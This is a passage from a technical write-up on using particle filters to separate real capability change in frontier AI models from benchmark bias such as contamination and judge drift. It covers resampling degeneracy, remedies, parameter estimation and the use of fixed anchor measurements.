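Koskela and colleagues use this to prove that the family tree of a small sample of particles approaches Kingman's coalescent as the number of particles grows. In this standard model from population genetics, each pair of lineages merges at the same constant rate going back in time. The expected time back to a common ancestor is then proportional to the number of particles. With an effective sample size of 500 every month, the most recent common ancestor is on average 500 months back for two particles and about 1,000 months back for a large group.

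The proof requires likelihoods and transition densities to stay within fixed bounds, a condition few realistic models meet. So Koskela and colleagues ran simulations with up to 8,192 particles on a model that violates it. The proportionality still held, even for the family tree of all the particles, and under four resampling schemes.

*Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (Brown, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) extends the proof to systematic resampling and related schemes. For a given set of weights, these schemes merge ancestries more slowly than multinomial resampling. When all weights are equal, systematic resampling copies every particle exactly once.

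These times are reassuringly long for a monthly tracker. Most of the damage comes in months with surprising data. In April, the effective sample size with 1,000 bootstrap particles was three, which gave any two particles a one-in-three chance of sharing a parent. That one month merged about as much ancestry as 15 years at an effective sample size of 500.

### Which errors fade

A filter's small random errors could accumulate from month to month, moving it further from the exact answer, unless the filter forgets. A filter forgets if two different starting beliefs, updated on the same scores, converge to the same posterior. The effect of an old error then fades in the same way as the effect of an old belief.

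Kantas and colleagues explain that if the influence of past states fades exponentially fast, the error in estimates of recent states stays within a bound that does not grow with time, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of particles. This guarantee does not extend to estimates of whole histories, for which the constant in the error bound typically grows exponentially with the length of the record. The variance of estimated sums over the whole history grows at least in proportion to t²/N after t rounds, even when the influence of past states fades this fast.

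*On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (Karjalainen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states the assumptions behind a strong version of this result. The density of moving from any state to any other and the likelihood must each lie between two positive constants. If the largest density were twice the smallest, and the same held for the likelihood, the root-mean-square error for a quantity with a range of one would be at most 32/√N, or 0.032 with a million particles. The paper also shows that the cloud of particles itself forgets its starting positions in a number of steps proportional to log N, whereas earlier theory allowed for a number that grows exponentially with N.

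A random walk in capability violates these assumptions, because some steps are almost impossible on an unbounded scale. Fearnhead and Künsch call the assumptions unrealistically strong and cite later proofs that need only weaker ones. According to Kantas and colleagues, forgetting also holds when the observations are informative enough to keep the hidden state within a bounded region.

A filter that starts with θ + b too high gets scores below its prediction and usually soon corrects itself. This correction weakens near a benchmark's ceiling, where a score sets almost no upper limit on θ + b. There is no correction along the unidentified direction, because no score can reveal a wrong split between capability and bias.

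### False certainty about the bias

The running model allows an exact calculation of what resampling does in that direction. Define

δ = 0.2θ − 0.8b

Capability is then 0.8(θ + b) + δ. The first term is the share of θ + b that the tracker assigns to capability, and δ is the part of capability that the scores do not determine. The monthly step in δ has variance 0.2² × 0.04 + 0.8² × 0.01 = 0.008 and is independent of the step in θ + b, so a particle's weight does not depend on its value of δ. If the starting point is known, the exact variance of δ after t months is 0.008t, as calculated earlier for a benchmark with unlimited items.

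Resampling nevertheless copies some values of δ and drops others. With equal weights and multinomial resampling, each round reduces the expected variance among the particles by a factor of 1 − 1/N, and the next step adds fresh noise with variance v:

V_(t+1) = (1 − 1/N) · V_t + v

The variance among the particles levels off at N · v, while the exact variance keeps growing as t · v. The table gives the standard deviation of δ in logits, calculated from the expected variance.

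| Particles | After 24 months | After 120 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Exact | 0.44 | 0.98 |

With ten particles, the filter's uncertainty stops growing after about two years because resampling leaves particles that share recent ancestors and so have similar values. An evaluator could easily mistake this for evidence that the scores had begun to reveal the bias. Unequal weights make the problem worse, roughly as if the filter had only as many particles as its effective sample size.

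The missing variance appears as differences between runs. Repeated ten-particle runs on the same scores would each give a standard deviation of about 0.27 after 24 months, but their estimates of δ would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.35. For larger filters, the variance between runs is about t²v/(2N), which again grows with the square of time because δ is the sum of all past steps. After 24 months, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.05 logits with 1,000 particles and 0.0015 with a million.

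Resampling works well for θ + b because the particles quickly regain their diversity. One month's steps have a variance of 0.05, about four times the posterior variance of θ + b after a typical test. Fearnhead and Künsch identify the ratio of these two variances as the crucial one. For δ, the ratio is only 1/24 after 24 months, so a month's steps restore very little of the spread lost in a bad round of resampling.

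A single bad round can cause severe degeneracy. Suppose a filter has 1,000 particles and only normal steps, and the benchmark's scoring changes by one logit in month 12. A loss factor of about 800 leaves about one effective particle, and resampling fills the filter with copies of that particle's history. A month later, the standard deviation of δ among the particles would be about 0.09 logits instead of the exact value of 0.32. The estimate would also have a random error that no later score on the benchmark could correct.

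The problem remains even when capability and bias are allowed to jump. In the earlier example, the probability that capability had jumped was 64%. If only three independent histories survive, and each attributes the jump to capability with that probability, all three agree on the cause in 31% of runs. The filter then assigns that cause a probability of 100%, although it is the less probable one in about one in seven of those runs.

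### How serious the danger is

Tracking a frontier model is easy in some respects. The tracker receives perhaps 24 scores in two years, so a million particles need only 24 million evaluations of a simple likelihood. The gradual loss of ancestors is also negligible at this scale. With equal weights and multinomial resampling, about 74,000 of the original million histories would still have descendants at the end, and the variance of δ would be about 0.001% too small.

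A large surprise causes more severe degeneracy. With normal steps, a million particles still leave about 1,200 effective ones after April's score. But if a result on 500 items moved by two logits, the formula above gives a loss factor of about 10¹⁴, and no practical number of particles would be enough. Jump terms in the model make such moves less improbable, but few particles may land near the right value.

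#### Many benchmarks at once

Adding more benchmarks to separate capability from bias can also cause a collapse. The table shows the loss factor in a month without surprise, for benchmarks of 500 items each. All benchmarks share one bias in the middle column, while in the last column each has its own bias with a monthly variance of 0.01.

| Number of benchmarks | One shared bias | Separate biases |
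|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 27 |
| 100 | 18 | 1.4 billion |

Ten benchmarks with a shared bias act like one test of 5,000 items, so a particle needs an accurate value only for θ + b. If each benchmark has its own bias, the particle needs an accurate value of that sum for all ten at once. Random fluctuations in the scores add to the loss, which is a factor of about 1,100 in a typical month with ten separate biases.

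*Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) proves for a broad class of models that the largest weight tends to one as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of particles grows exponentially with it. *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (2015) explains that the number of particles must be exponential in the variance of the log-likelihood across particles, rather than in the raw number of dimensions. This variance can stay small in a large system if the data carry little information about most of it. The two columns of the table show the same distinction, since both describe the same number of scores.

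#### Quantities that never move

Degeneracy affects a static parameter, such as the slope of a benchmark's response curve, more than it affects bias, because a static parameter receives no fresh noise. Resampling can only remove values of the parameter. Erol, Wu and colleagues (2016) observe in *Towards Practical Bayesian Parameter and State Estimation* that a plain particle filter fails to explore the possible values, so estimating such constants requires separate methods. An uncertain starting bias behaves in the same way. The scores carry no information about it, yet its variance among the particles is multiplied by 1 − 1/N in every equal-weight round.

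### Remedies

#### Proposals that use the score

The optimal proposal described earlier raised April's effective sample size from 3 to 1,000. Resampling also eliminates fewer ancestors when the particles are evenly weighted. According to Fearnhead and Künsch, auxiliary filters have much more even weights only if the observations are informative compared with the dependence between successive states. The running model meets this condition for θ + b, whose steps have about three times the variance of the measurement noise in a 500-item test.

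When many benchmarks each have their own bias, a good proposal must use all the scores together. A proposal that adjusts only capability would draw each particle's biases without using the scores, and these biases cause most of the loss in the last column of the table above.

#### Tempering

Tempering introduces a score gradually. The filter weights the particles by the likelihood raised to a small power, such as 0.04, resamples them, and moves them slightly. It repeats these steps with further powers until the powers add up to one.

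For a surprise of one logit on 500 items, six stages are enough to keep the loss factor at about two or less per stage, compared with 5,800 in a single step. This assumes the moves restore the particles' diversity between stages. If they don't, the filter resamples the same few histories six times. Fearnhead and Künsch warn that suitable moves are hard to design when the model's transitions have no usable formula, but the running model's normal steps have one. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) expresses doubt that tempering prevents collapse in very large systems.

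#### Move steps

A move step changes a particle after resampling, using a Markov chain Monte Carlo update that leaves the posterior unchanged. To move a particle along the unidentified direction, the program proposes raising capability by h and lowering bias by h over some stretch of its history, which leaves every expected score the same. It then accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the altered steps are under the model.

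Such moves make copies of one history differ again. They restore diversity in the early months only if they rewrite those months too, so each update takes more computation as the record grows. Erol and colleagues mention a proposal to make moves less often as time passes, which keeps the average computation per update constant. A record of 24 monthly scores is short enough for an evaluator to rewrite whole histories.

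#### Integrating out the linear part

The best remedy for false certainty is to avoid simulating δ. Fearnhead and Künsch describe the general technique, called Rao–Blackwellisation. If part of the state is linear and normal once the rest is known, a Kalman filter can track that part exactly inside each particle.

In the running model, each particle then needs to simulate only θ + b. Given that path and a known starting point, capability in month t is normal with

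mean = θ_0 + 0.8 × (change in θ + b since the start)

variance = 0.008t

Resampling cannot shrink this variance, because it is calculated from a formula rather than from the spread of the particles. Even with ten particles, the tracker would estimate the uncertainty about δ correctly, although it would track θ + b poorly.

The revised model needs a little more simulation because contamination grows by exponentially distributed amounts and scoring jumps either happen or don't. Each particle must still draw the size of every contamination step and the months in which jumps occur. Once these are fixed, the remaining steps in capability and bias are normally distributed and the same method applies. Resampling can still remove all the particles with a capability jump or all those with a bias jump, so an evaluator should make sure that enough particles represent each.

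#### Softer likelihoods

Another option is to weaken the likelihood for outlying results. Fearnhead and Künsch describe robust filters that do this and report that it also reduces the loss of particles. This suits a tracker that sometimes receives a corrupted score, such as one from a failed test run. It is a poor choice when the change is lasting, because the filter would treat the first evidence of a new model or judge as an error and respond late.

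#### Recovering the past

The surviving ancestors are a poor sample for estimating the state in an earlier month. Backward sampling instead uses all the particles the filter stored for each month, including those without descendants. It starts from a particle in the last month and works backwards, choosing each predecessor with probability proportional to the predecessor's weight times the transition density from it to the particle already chosen for the following month.

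In *Uniform Stability of a Particle Approximation of the Optimal Filter Derivative* (2011), Del Moral, Doucet and Singh compared the two approaches on a related problem, measuring how sensitive the filter is to the model's parameters. The variance of the method based on surviving ancestors grew at least linearly with time, but the backward method's variance stayed bounded if the influence of the model's past states fades over time. The backward method compares every particle with every predecessor, so its computation grows with N². That is a million comparisons a month for 1,000 particles and a trillion for a million particles. Kantas and colleagues describe versions that reduce the computation by drawing predecessors at random.

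A simpler method, fixed-lag smoothing, stops resampling a month's state after a set number of months. It assumes that later results contain little information about distant months. If a measurement that isolates the bias arrives after a year, this method cannot use it to correct the older estimates.

### Checking for collapse

The effective sample size is the most common warning sign of degeneracy, but it can miss problems. In principle, it is the number of independent draws from the posterior that would give an estimate as precise as the one from the weighted particles. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) and *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) both define it through the ratio of the two estimators' variances. The usual formula only approximates this ratio, and the *Survey* warns that the two can differ substantially. Elvira, Martino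 and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that, given all the assumptions in its derivation, the formula is hard to regard as even a reasonable approximation.

An alternative formula in the *Survey* is one divided by the largest weight. For the five-particle example, it gives 2.1, compared with 2.2 from the usual formula. Both formulas use only the weights, so neither accounts for where the particles are or what the evaluator wants to estimate.

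Immediately after resampling, all weights are equal and the effective sample size is N, even if every particle is a copy of the same history. The effective sample size also cannot reveal that the filter has missed a plausible explanation, because the weights only compare existing particles with one another. With 1,000 bootstrap particles and the earlier jump rule, about one run in ten would have no particle within 0.2 logits of the value that fits April's score.

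Repeating the whole analysis with different random seeds is a better check. The capability estimates should differ between runs by much less than the standard deviation computed within each run. If that standard deviation is 0.1 logits and the estimates are scattered over half a logit, the filter has collapsed. The evaluator should compare capability and bias separately, because runs can produce similar values of θ + b but different values of θ and b. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run may miss the same rare jump if the proposal almost never draws it.

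The second check is to count ancestors. The program labels each particle in the first month, passes the labels on to the copies, and records how many labels survive and how much weight each one holds. It should relabel the particles just before any large change in the score. If three labels then hold nearly all the weight after the change, the filter's probability of a bias jump is based on about three draws. Brown and colleagues note that statisticians also use such family trees to estimate the variance of a filter's results from a single run.

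For one benchmark with the running model's normal steps, the evaluator can also compare the filter's output with the exact answer. If the starting bias is known, the exact standard deviation of capability is at least √(0.008t). If the filter's estimate is smaller, the cause is lost particles rather than more information about the bias.

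## Estimating how fast capability and bias move

In the running model, the tracker assigns 80% of every movement in θ + b to capability because capability steps have four times the variance of bias steps. Those two variances, q_θ and q_b, are static parameters, and their values so far have been illustrative. An evaluator can learn their total from the scores, but not their ratio, which sets the split. Numbers without a named source are again calculated from the illustrative values.

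### What the scores reveal

If capability and bias both take normal steps, each monthly change in θ + b is normal with variance q_θ + q_b. A single benchmark's scores depend on the two variances only through this sum, so swapping their values changes nothing the evaluator can observe.

The evaluator can learn the total variance, but slowly. An estimate from T monthly changes has a relative standard error of about √(2/T), which is 29% after 24 months if the benchmark has unlimited items. With 500 items, the error is about 42% because test noise causes part of the observed movement.

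The evaluator's estimate of the ratio comes entirely from the prior. Suppose q_θ and q_b have independent, identical exponential priors. Given their total, capability's share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and it stays uniform after any number of scores. The posterior for q_θ still narrows, because a total of 0.05, for example, rules out any larger value of q_θ. An evaluator could easily mistake this narrowing for evidence about the split.

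The ratio does affect the scores if bias fades. With φ = 0.9, part of each bias step later reverses, so successive changes in θ + b have a correlation of about −0.01. Detecting a correlation that small would take several centuries of monthly scores.

Several benchmarks reveal more. Let each benchmark's monthly change be the sum of a capability step, a drift that all benchmarks share (variance q_s) and a drift of its own (variance q_e). Then

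variance of the difference between two benchmarks' changes = 2q_e

covariance of two benchmarks' changes = q_θ + q_s

We can estimate q_e, the rate at which the benchmarks' separate biases move, from the disagreements between benchmarks. With ten benchmarks and unlimited items, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 10% after 24 months. The movement that benchmarks share only lets us estimate the sum of q_θ for capability and q_s for shared bias. A covariance of 0.045 could therefore come entirely from capability, entirely from shared bias, or from both.

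The choice of benchmarks affects how much drift the evaluator can distinguish from capability. If one judge marks five benchmarks and a second judge marks another five, drift in either judge makes the scores on its five benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with the other scores. The evaluator can then estimate the variance of that drift, but still can't separate drift common to all ten benchmarks from capability.

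### Why a static parameter cannot simply join the particle state

We cannot estimate q_θ + q_b, or a benchmark's slope, by giving each particle its own value and using the weights to separate good values from bad. The program draws the values only once, at the start, and resampling can only remove them.

Kantas and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of forgetting. Because a constant never changes, an early error in its estimate never fades. They cite a proof that the error variance grows at least polynomially with time, even in a model with no hidden state, and grows faster when there are more unknown constants.

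Gellert and Schlögl (2018) show this for almost the same quantity in *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation*. They estimate the volatility of a random walk whose position is visible, which is like estimating the total step size from a benchmark with unlimited items. The exact posterior is known here, so they could measure the largest gap between its cumulative distribution and the filter's. With resampling alone, the gap grew towards 1, its maximum, because the exact posterior kept narrowing around the right value while the filter had settled on a single value slightly to one side.

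### Repairs for constant parameters

#### Small noise with shrinkage

The oldest fix adds a little random noise to every particle's parameter value at each update, which creates new values. The noise also makes the posterior too wide, because the filter now models a constant as changing over time. Gellert and Schlögl point out that noise of fixed variance keeps the posterior's variance above some minimum, however much data arrives.

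Liu and West's method, published in 2001, pulls the values together before adding the noise. Let ψ_i be particle i's value, for example the logarithm of a step variance, which keeps the variance itself positive. Let ψ̄ be the weighted average of these values and V their weighted variance. After resampling, the program draws each new value from a normal distribution with

mean = a · ψ_i + (1 − a) · ψ̄

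variance = h² · V, where a = √(1 − h²)

The pull reduces the variance to a²V and the noise adds h²V, so the total remains V. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for State and Parameter Estimation* (Nemeth, Fearnhead and Mihaylova, 2015) uses h² = 0.01, which makes a about 0.995. Without the pull, noise of that size would inflate the variance by 1% per update, or 27% over 24 updates. In Gellert and Schlögl's test, the gap to the exact posterior stayed roughly constant with this method.

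The method preserves the average and the variance but gradually turns a lopsided or two-peaked distribution into a normal one. It also separates each parameter value from the history that produced the particle's weight. Kantas and colleagues say such methods can work well in practice, but warn that they need considerable tuning and that the resulting bias is hard to quantify. Tulsyan and colleagues propose a rule that sets the amount of noise automatically, which addresses the tuning but not the bias.

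#### Sufficient statistics and particle learning

A second group of methods draws new parameter values from their exact distribution given a particle's history. For some parameters a few running totals, called sufficient statistics, contain everything the history has to offer. For the variance of normal steps these are the number of steps and the sum of their squares. If the prior for q_θ is an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters A and B, then after t steps

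q_θ given the history ~ inverse-gamma(A + t/2, B + (sum of squared capability steps)/2)

Particle learning combines this with the auxiliary filter. Each month the program

1. resamples particles according to how well their predicted states fit the new score;
2. draws each particle's next state;
3. updates its running totals;
4. draws a new parameter value from the formula.

The method adds no artificial noise, so the target distribution stays the same. But it needs a parameter with such a formula, which the step variances have but the slope and ceiling of the response curve lack.

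The running totals also have a weakness because they summarise the whole history, and resampled particles share their early history. Two particles with a common ancestor in month 20 have identical totals for the first 20 months, so their new draws are less independent than they look. This is especially misleading for the ratio of q_θ to q_b. No score corrects the ratio, so a filter with few particles can drift to one value by chance and understate the uncertainty.

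Kantas and colleagues tested particle learning on a linear model with normal noise, whose posterior they could compute almost exactly. The unknown constants were the variances of the hidden state's steps and of the measurement noise. They ran the method 100 times on the same 50,000 simulated observations, with 5,000 particles. After about 15,000 observations, the variance of the estimates across runs rose steeply relative to the true posterior variance. The posterior variance estimated within a typical run shrank relative to the true one, so each run covered only a small part of the posterior. The relative variance of the estimated evidence grew with the square of the number of observations, whereas it would grow linearly in a well-behaved filter.

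Using a shorter record and more particles did not fully solve the problem. With 5,000 observations and 10,000 particles, the estimates of how strongly the state persists were consistently inaccurate. The estimates of the noise variance were better but still varied between runs. Kantas and colleagues could not explain why the estimates were so much worse for some parameters than for others.

A tracker with 24 monthly scores has far fewer than 15,000 observations, so one surprising month is a greater danger than slow accumulation of error. The test was also easier than the tracker's task in one respect, because measurement noise disappears by the next observation while state steps persist, which lets the data separate the two variances. Steps in capability and steps in bias both persist, so their variances are harder to separate.

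#### Nested filters and SMC²

Another approach nests particle filters inside an outer filter. Each outer particle is a parameter value with its own inner particle filter for the hidden state. When a score arrives, each inner filter estimates the probability of that score under its parameter value, and the outer filter multiplies that particle's weight by the estimate.

SMC² still has to refresh the outer values when their effective sample size falls too low. It resamples them, proposes a new value for each, runs an inner filter for each proposal over the entire record so far, and accepts or rejects the proposal. Each refresh therefore takes more computation as the record grows. Kantas and colleagues add that the number of inner particles should grow too, which rules the method out for fast data streams.

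Crisan and Míguez (2018), in *Uniform convergence over time of a nested particle filtering scheme*, avoid going back over old data by leaving most outer values where they are and moving a small random fraction to nearby values. With 10,000 outer particles, the fraction is at most 1%. They prove that the error stays within a bound that does not grow with time if the possible parameter values lie in a bounded region, the posteriors are stable and the inner filters respond smoothly to the parameters. They also prove that the scheme finds the true value if the exact posterior concentrates there, which it never does for the ratio of q_θ to q_b.

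#### Particle MCMC on the whole record

If speed does not matter, the evaluator can rerun everything each month. Particle MCMC starts from some parameter values, proposes new ones, runs a particle filter over the full record under the proposal, and accepts it with probability

min(1, ratio of estimated evidence × ratio of priors × correction for the proposal)

Although the estimate of the evidence is noisy, the procedure's long-run distribution is the exact posterior for any number of particles. But with too few particles, a chance overestimate can leave the procedure stuck at one value for a long time. Kantas and colleagues report advice to use enough particles that the standard deviation of the log of the estimated evidence is about 1.2 to 1.3. The number of particles must then grow in proportion to the length of the record, so the computation per proposal grows with the square of that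 length. In a comparison on 1,000 observations with equal computation, particle Gibbs, a related method, varied less between runs than particle learning.

For a frontier model with 24 monthly scores, 10,000 proposals with 1,000 particles each require 240 million particle updates, which an ordinary computer can handle. An evaluator with monthly results therefore has little reason to accept the approximations of the faster methods.

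In the running model with normal steps, the scores depend only on the total variance, so a simpler method is enough. The evaluator can run a filter for θ + b at about 20 values of that total and weight the results by their evidence, then use the ratio in the share formula.

### Parameters that really change

So far the unknown parameter has been constant, so its uncertainty should shrink towards zero as data arrive. But some parameters change. For example, a provider may switch from yearly to monthly releases, which raises q_θ. By then, a method that assumes a constant parameter will have concentrated its particles around the old value, with few or none near the new one.

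#### Abrupt changes

Nemeth and colleagues built a filter for parameters that stay constant for a while and then jump. At each update, the filter makes two versions of every particle, one with its current parameter value and one with a fresh value from the prior. It weights each version by how well it fits the new observation and by the assumed probability of a change or no change, then resamples from the doubled set. Between changes, it refines the parameter value with Liu and West's method or particle learning.

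They simulated an aircraft-like target that changed its turn rate nine times in 400 steps, and compared the filter, run with 5,000 particles, against a standard method that switches among a fixed set of models. The table gives the average position error.

| Unknown quantities | New filter | Bank of models |
|---|---|---|
| Turn rate | 81 m | 110 m (20 models), 93 m (60 models) |
| Turn rate and motion noise | 83 m | 139 m (20 models), 127 m (60 models) |
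| Turn rate, motion noise and measurement noise | 102 m | 156 m (45 models) |

A filter given the true parameters had an error of 62 metres, so learning the turn rate still increased the error noticeably. The plain Liu and West filter lost the target soon after the first turn.

The assumed probability of a change did not have to be exact. The true frequency was about 0.025 per step, and values between 0.01 and 0.05 gave the lowest errors. At 0.001 the filter made larger errors after each turn but kept following the target. This is encouraging for an evaluator who knows only roughly how often a provider replaces its model. But the evaluator's problem is harder, because a benchmark score never shows whether capability or bias has jumped, while a target's turn is visible in its position within a few steps.

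#### Continuous change

*When Artificial Parameter Evolution Gets Real* (Arnold, 2022) uses the random walk to describe real changes in a parameter. In one simulation, the size of a population depends on an unknown restocking rate that rises and falls in waves. The filter estimates this rate using 1,000 particles and 300 noisy measurements of the population. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves too little and its narrow intervals miss the true rate. With a step size of 1, it follows the waves with a slight delay. With a step size of 5, it still follows them, but its intervals are very wide.

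Arnold then let the filter estimate the step size too, using Liu and West's method. For the waves, the estimate settled at about 1.95, with 95% of the values between 1.62 and 2.29. In a second system, where the true parameter was constant, it fell to about 0.1, close to the smallest value allowed. The filter can therefore learn step sizes when the rest of the system is known. In these tests it had the correct equations and fixed noise variances, and no drifting bias affected the measurements.

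When the restocking rate jumped from 10 to 80 and stayed there, the estimated step size converged tightly to 4.67, and only 7.4% of the particles survived resampling in the worst update. One constant step size had to account for both the jump and the steady rate after it, so the estimated rate stayed more uncertain than it needed to be. The same would happen to a tracker that allows only normally distributed steps. In a 24-month record with a total variance of 0.05, one jump of 1.5 logits would raise the estimated variance to about 0.14. The evaluator should therefore estimate jumps separately from ordinary steps.

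#### Faster adaptation

Gellert and Schlögl changed the volatility of their random walk after 10,000 steps. The Liu and West filter moved towards the new value, but very slowly, because its noise had shrunk along with its posterior. Adding extra noise of fixed size sped it up but made its estimates erratic. They then gave every particle its own amount of extra noise and let that amount vary at random too. Particles with less noise do better in calm periods, but after the change, those with more noise reach the new value sooner and are copied more often. This filter adapted much faster and was steadier before the change.

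The average amount of extra noise is also a warning sign that the volatility is changing. In the paper's simulations, it declined towards zero when the volatility was constant, rose sharply at a sudden change, and levelled off when the volatility kept moving. The drawback is that the particles no longer represent the posterior of any fixed model, so their spread is not a reliable measure of uncertainty.

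Monthly scores are too few to reveal much about step variances. If the total variance doubled and the evaluator had a year of scores on each side of the change, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors, even with unlimited items.

#### Batches of noisy data

In *Time-dependent multiparameter estimation for quantum experiments via online-offline sequential Monte-Carlo method*, Manoworakul, Ralph and colleagues (2026) estimate the drifting parameters of superconducting circuits from very noisy signals. The signals arrive very quickly and the parameters drift slowly, so the team divides the signals into batches, averages each batch, and treats the parameters as constant within it. When too few particles carry significant weight, the filter resamples and perturbs them, then reweights each one by how much better or worse its new value explains the batch so far than its old value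 did. The final particles from one batch become the prior for the next, which lets the estimates drift between batches.

One experiment supplied about 1.16 million signal traces in 113 batches. The method estimated four quantities together, including an unknown offset in the signal, a form of measurement bias. In a second experiment, it detected a sudden parameter jump that the standard calibration had missed. The paper is less clear about accuracy. Its abstract describes the first experiment's estimates as better than the standard calibration, but its introduction calls the accuracy comparable.

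A month's test already resembles one of these batches, with 500 answers averaged into a score while the model stays fixed. The treatment of the offset is harder to transfer because it relies on the laws of quantum mechanics, which predict how the rest of the signal should vary over time and so make a constant offset stand out. Manoworakul and colleagues check their estimates by reconstructing the signal from them. That check could not detect an error that leaves the signal unchanged, as happens when an error in capability is cancelled by an opposite error in bias.

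### Where priors for the step sizes can come from

Since scores cannot supply the ratio, the evaluator needs a prior based on other records. For changes that come in jumps,

variance per month = changes per month × average squared size of a change

Release histories help with the first factor. Chauvin and colleagues found about 0.07 suspected changes a month. At that rate, the changes would need a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.75 logits to produce the running model's q_θ of 0.04, which seems large for a sample that may include minor fine-tuning and new hardware. There were ten releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months, and at that rate a typical size of only 0.28 logits per release would produce the same q_θ.

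The sizes of the changes are harder to find. Truong and colleagues' estimates for GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark rose by 1.62 and then fell by 0.97 within ten months. If their scale is comparable with the running model's, these changes imply a variance of about 0.36 a month, seven times the running model's total. But this figure rests on only two changes, from an example chosen to show that a model can change. Even with ten releases, the variance estimate would have a relative standard error of about 45%.

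A more basic limit is that release histories record changes in scores, and so in θ + b. A new version may bring both a real gain in capability and more contamination. Companies are also more likely to release versions that scored well. The average gain per release therefore probably overstates the gain in capability.

Past scoring revisions give cleaner evidence about bias. If an evaluator marks the same answers with the old and the new judge, the whole difference in scores comes from the change of judge. A larger token budget requires new runs, but the difference on a fixed model still counts as bias in the running model. McFadyen and colleagues found a token-budget effect of about 0.48 logits on FrontierMath, from a starting score of 50%. One such change every two years would contribute 0.48²/24, or about 0.01 a month, which equals the running model's q_b. A record of past revisions includes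 only the changes someone noticed, so it misses slow judge drift.

Assuming, as before, that a new version adds 0.15 logits on average, contamination adds another contribution of about 0.003 a month at Chauvin and colleagues' rate of change and 0.024 at deepseek-chat's. The total for bias is then between 0.013 and 0.033. If q_θ is 0.04, the ratio of q_θ to q_b is between about 3 to 1 and 1.2 to 1, so the running model's ratio of 4 to 1 probably overstates how fast capability moves relative to bias.

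### The table an evaluator should report

Because the prior is this rough, an evaluator should report the capability estimates that the same scores give under several ratios of the two drift rates. A single estimate hides the assumed ratio, which is the assumption that matters most.

Suppose θ + b rises from 0 to 1.5 logits in 24 months. On the running model's curve, with its guessing floor of 25% and ceiling of 95%, the score then rises from 60% to 82%. The total step variance is 0.05 a month, the starting bias is known, and test noise is small enough to ignore. If r is capability's share of the total variance, the share formula gives

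expected capability gain = 1.5 · r

standard deviation = √(24 × 0.05 × r(1 − r))

| Ratio of q_θ to q_b | Capability gain (logits) | 95% interval | Probability of any gain | Probability of a gain above 1 logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 99.7% | 68% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.75 | −0.3 to 1.8 | 91% | 32% |
| 1 to 4 | 0.3 | −0.6 to 1.2 | 75% | 5% |
| Unknown, every share equally likely | 0.75 | −0.4 to 1.9 | 87% | 38% |

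All four rows fit the scores equally well. Capability has probably risen in every row, but whether it rose by more than a logit depends on the row.

The evaluator can also report the ratio at which a conclusion changes. The expected gain divided by its standard deviation equals

1.5 / √(24 × 0.05) × √(q_θ / q_b)

The probability that capability rose at all reaches 95% only if this value is at least 1.64, which requires q_θ to be at least 1.4 times q_b. Release histories and scoring revisions give a rough range of 1.2 to 3 for the ratio q_θ/q_b, so it could fall on either side of that threshold.

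## Fixed reference measurements that expose the bias

Benchmark scores cannot determine the ratio of q_θ to q_b, so the split between capability and bias depends on the evaluator's prior. An anchor, which is a measurement that holds one possible source of change fixed, can supply the missing evidence by letting the evaluator attribute a shift to something else. For example, if a new judge marks last year's stored answers differently, the judge must be the cause, because the answers are the same. As before, numbers without a named source are calculated from invented values.

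### A second likelihood

A benchmark score depends on θ + b. An anchor depends on θ alone or on b alone, and it enters a particle's weight as one more factor. In a month with a score k_t and a capability anchor that reads y_t, the bootstrap filter calculates

W_t = w_(t−1) · L(k_t | θ_t + b_t) · M(y_t | θ_t)

M is the probability of the anchor's reading given the particle's capability. If the anchor measures bias instead, the last factor becomes M(y_t | b_t). In a month without an anchor, that factor is 1. Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the random errors of the score and the anchor are independent.

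In the earlier five-particle example, two explanations of a score of 62 out of 100 each held 47.4% of the weight. One was a capability of 0.5 with no bias, and the other was a capability of 0 with a bias of 0.5. Suppose an unbiased test with a standard error of 0.2 logits now measures capability at 0.1. The weight of the bias explanation rises to 83%, and that of the capability explanation falls to 13%.

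Even an imprecise anchor can help distinguish a sudden change in capability from one in bias. When θ + b jumped by one logit in April, the probability that capability had jumped was 64%, and no later score could change it. If capability was 0 before the jump, an anchor reading of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.5 raises that probability to 90%. With a standard error of 0.2, the same reading would favour a capability jump by about 22,000 to 1.

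### What a reading every six months gains

Suppose again that the benchmark has unlimited items, so that θ + b is known exactly. Without anchors, the variance of capability grows by 0.008 a month, or 0.048 in six months. If A is the variance just after an anchor reading and R is the variance of the anchor's error, the cycle repeats itself when

A = (A + 0.048) · R / (A + 0.048 + R)

With a standard error of 0.2, R is 0.04 and A is 0.026. The standard deviation of capability is 0.16 logits just after a reading and rises to 0.27 just before the next one. Without anchors, it would reach 0.44 after two years and keep growing.

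| Standard error of the anchor | Interval between readings | Standard deviation just after a reading | Just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 12 months | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.28 | 3 months | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 6 months | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 6 months | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Achieving a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 items of well-matched difficulty on the plain logistic curve and about 200 on the running model's curve. Splitting the same number of items into smaller tests every three months lowers the peak uncertainty from 0.27 to 0.24. An evaluator who keeps the six-month interval would need four times as many items to reach 0.24, because most of the peak uncertainty comes from drift since the last test.

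Anchors also make the estimate less sensitive to the assumed ratio of drift rates. For the earlier rise of 1.5 logits in two years, assuming a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 4 changed the estimated capability gain by 0.9 logits. With a steady rise and four anchor readings, the two estimates would differ by only 0.12 logits after the fourth reading.

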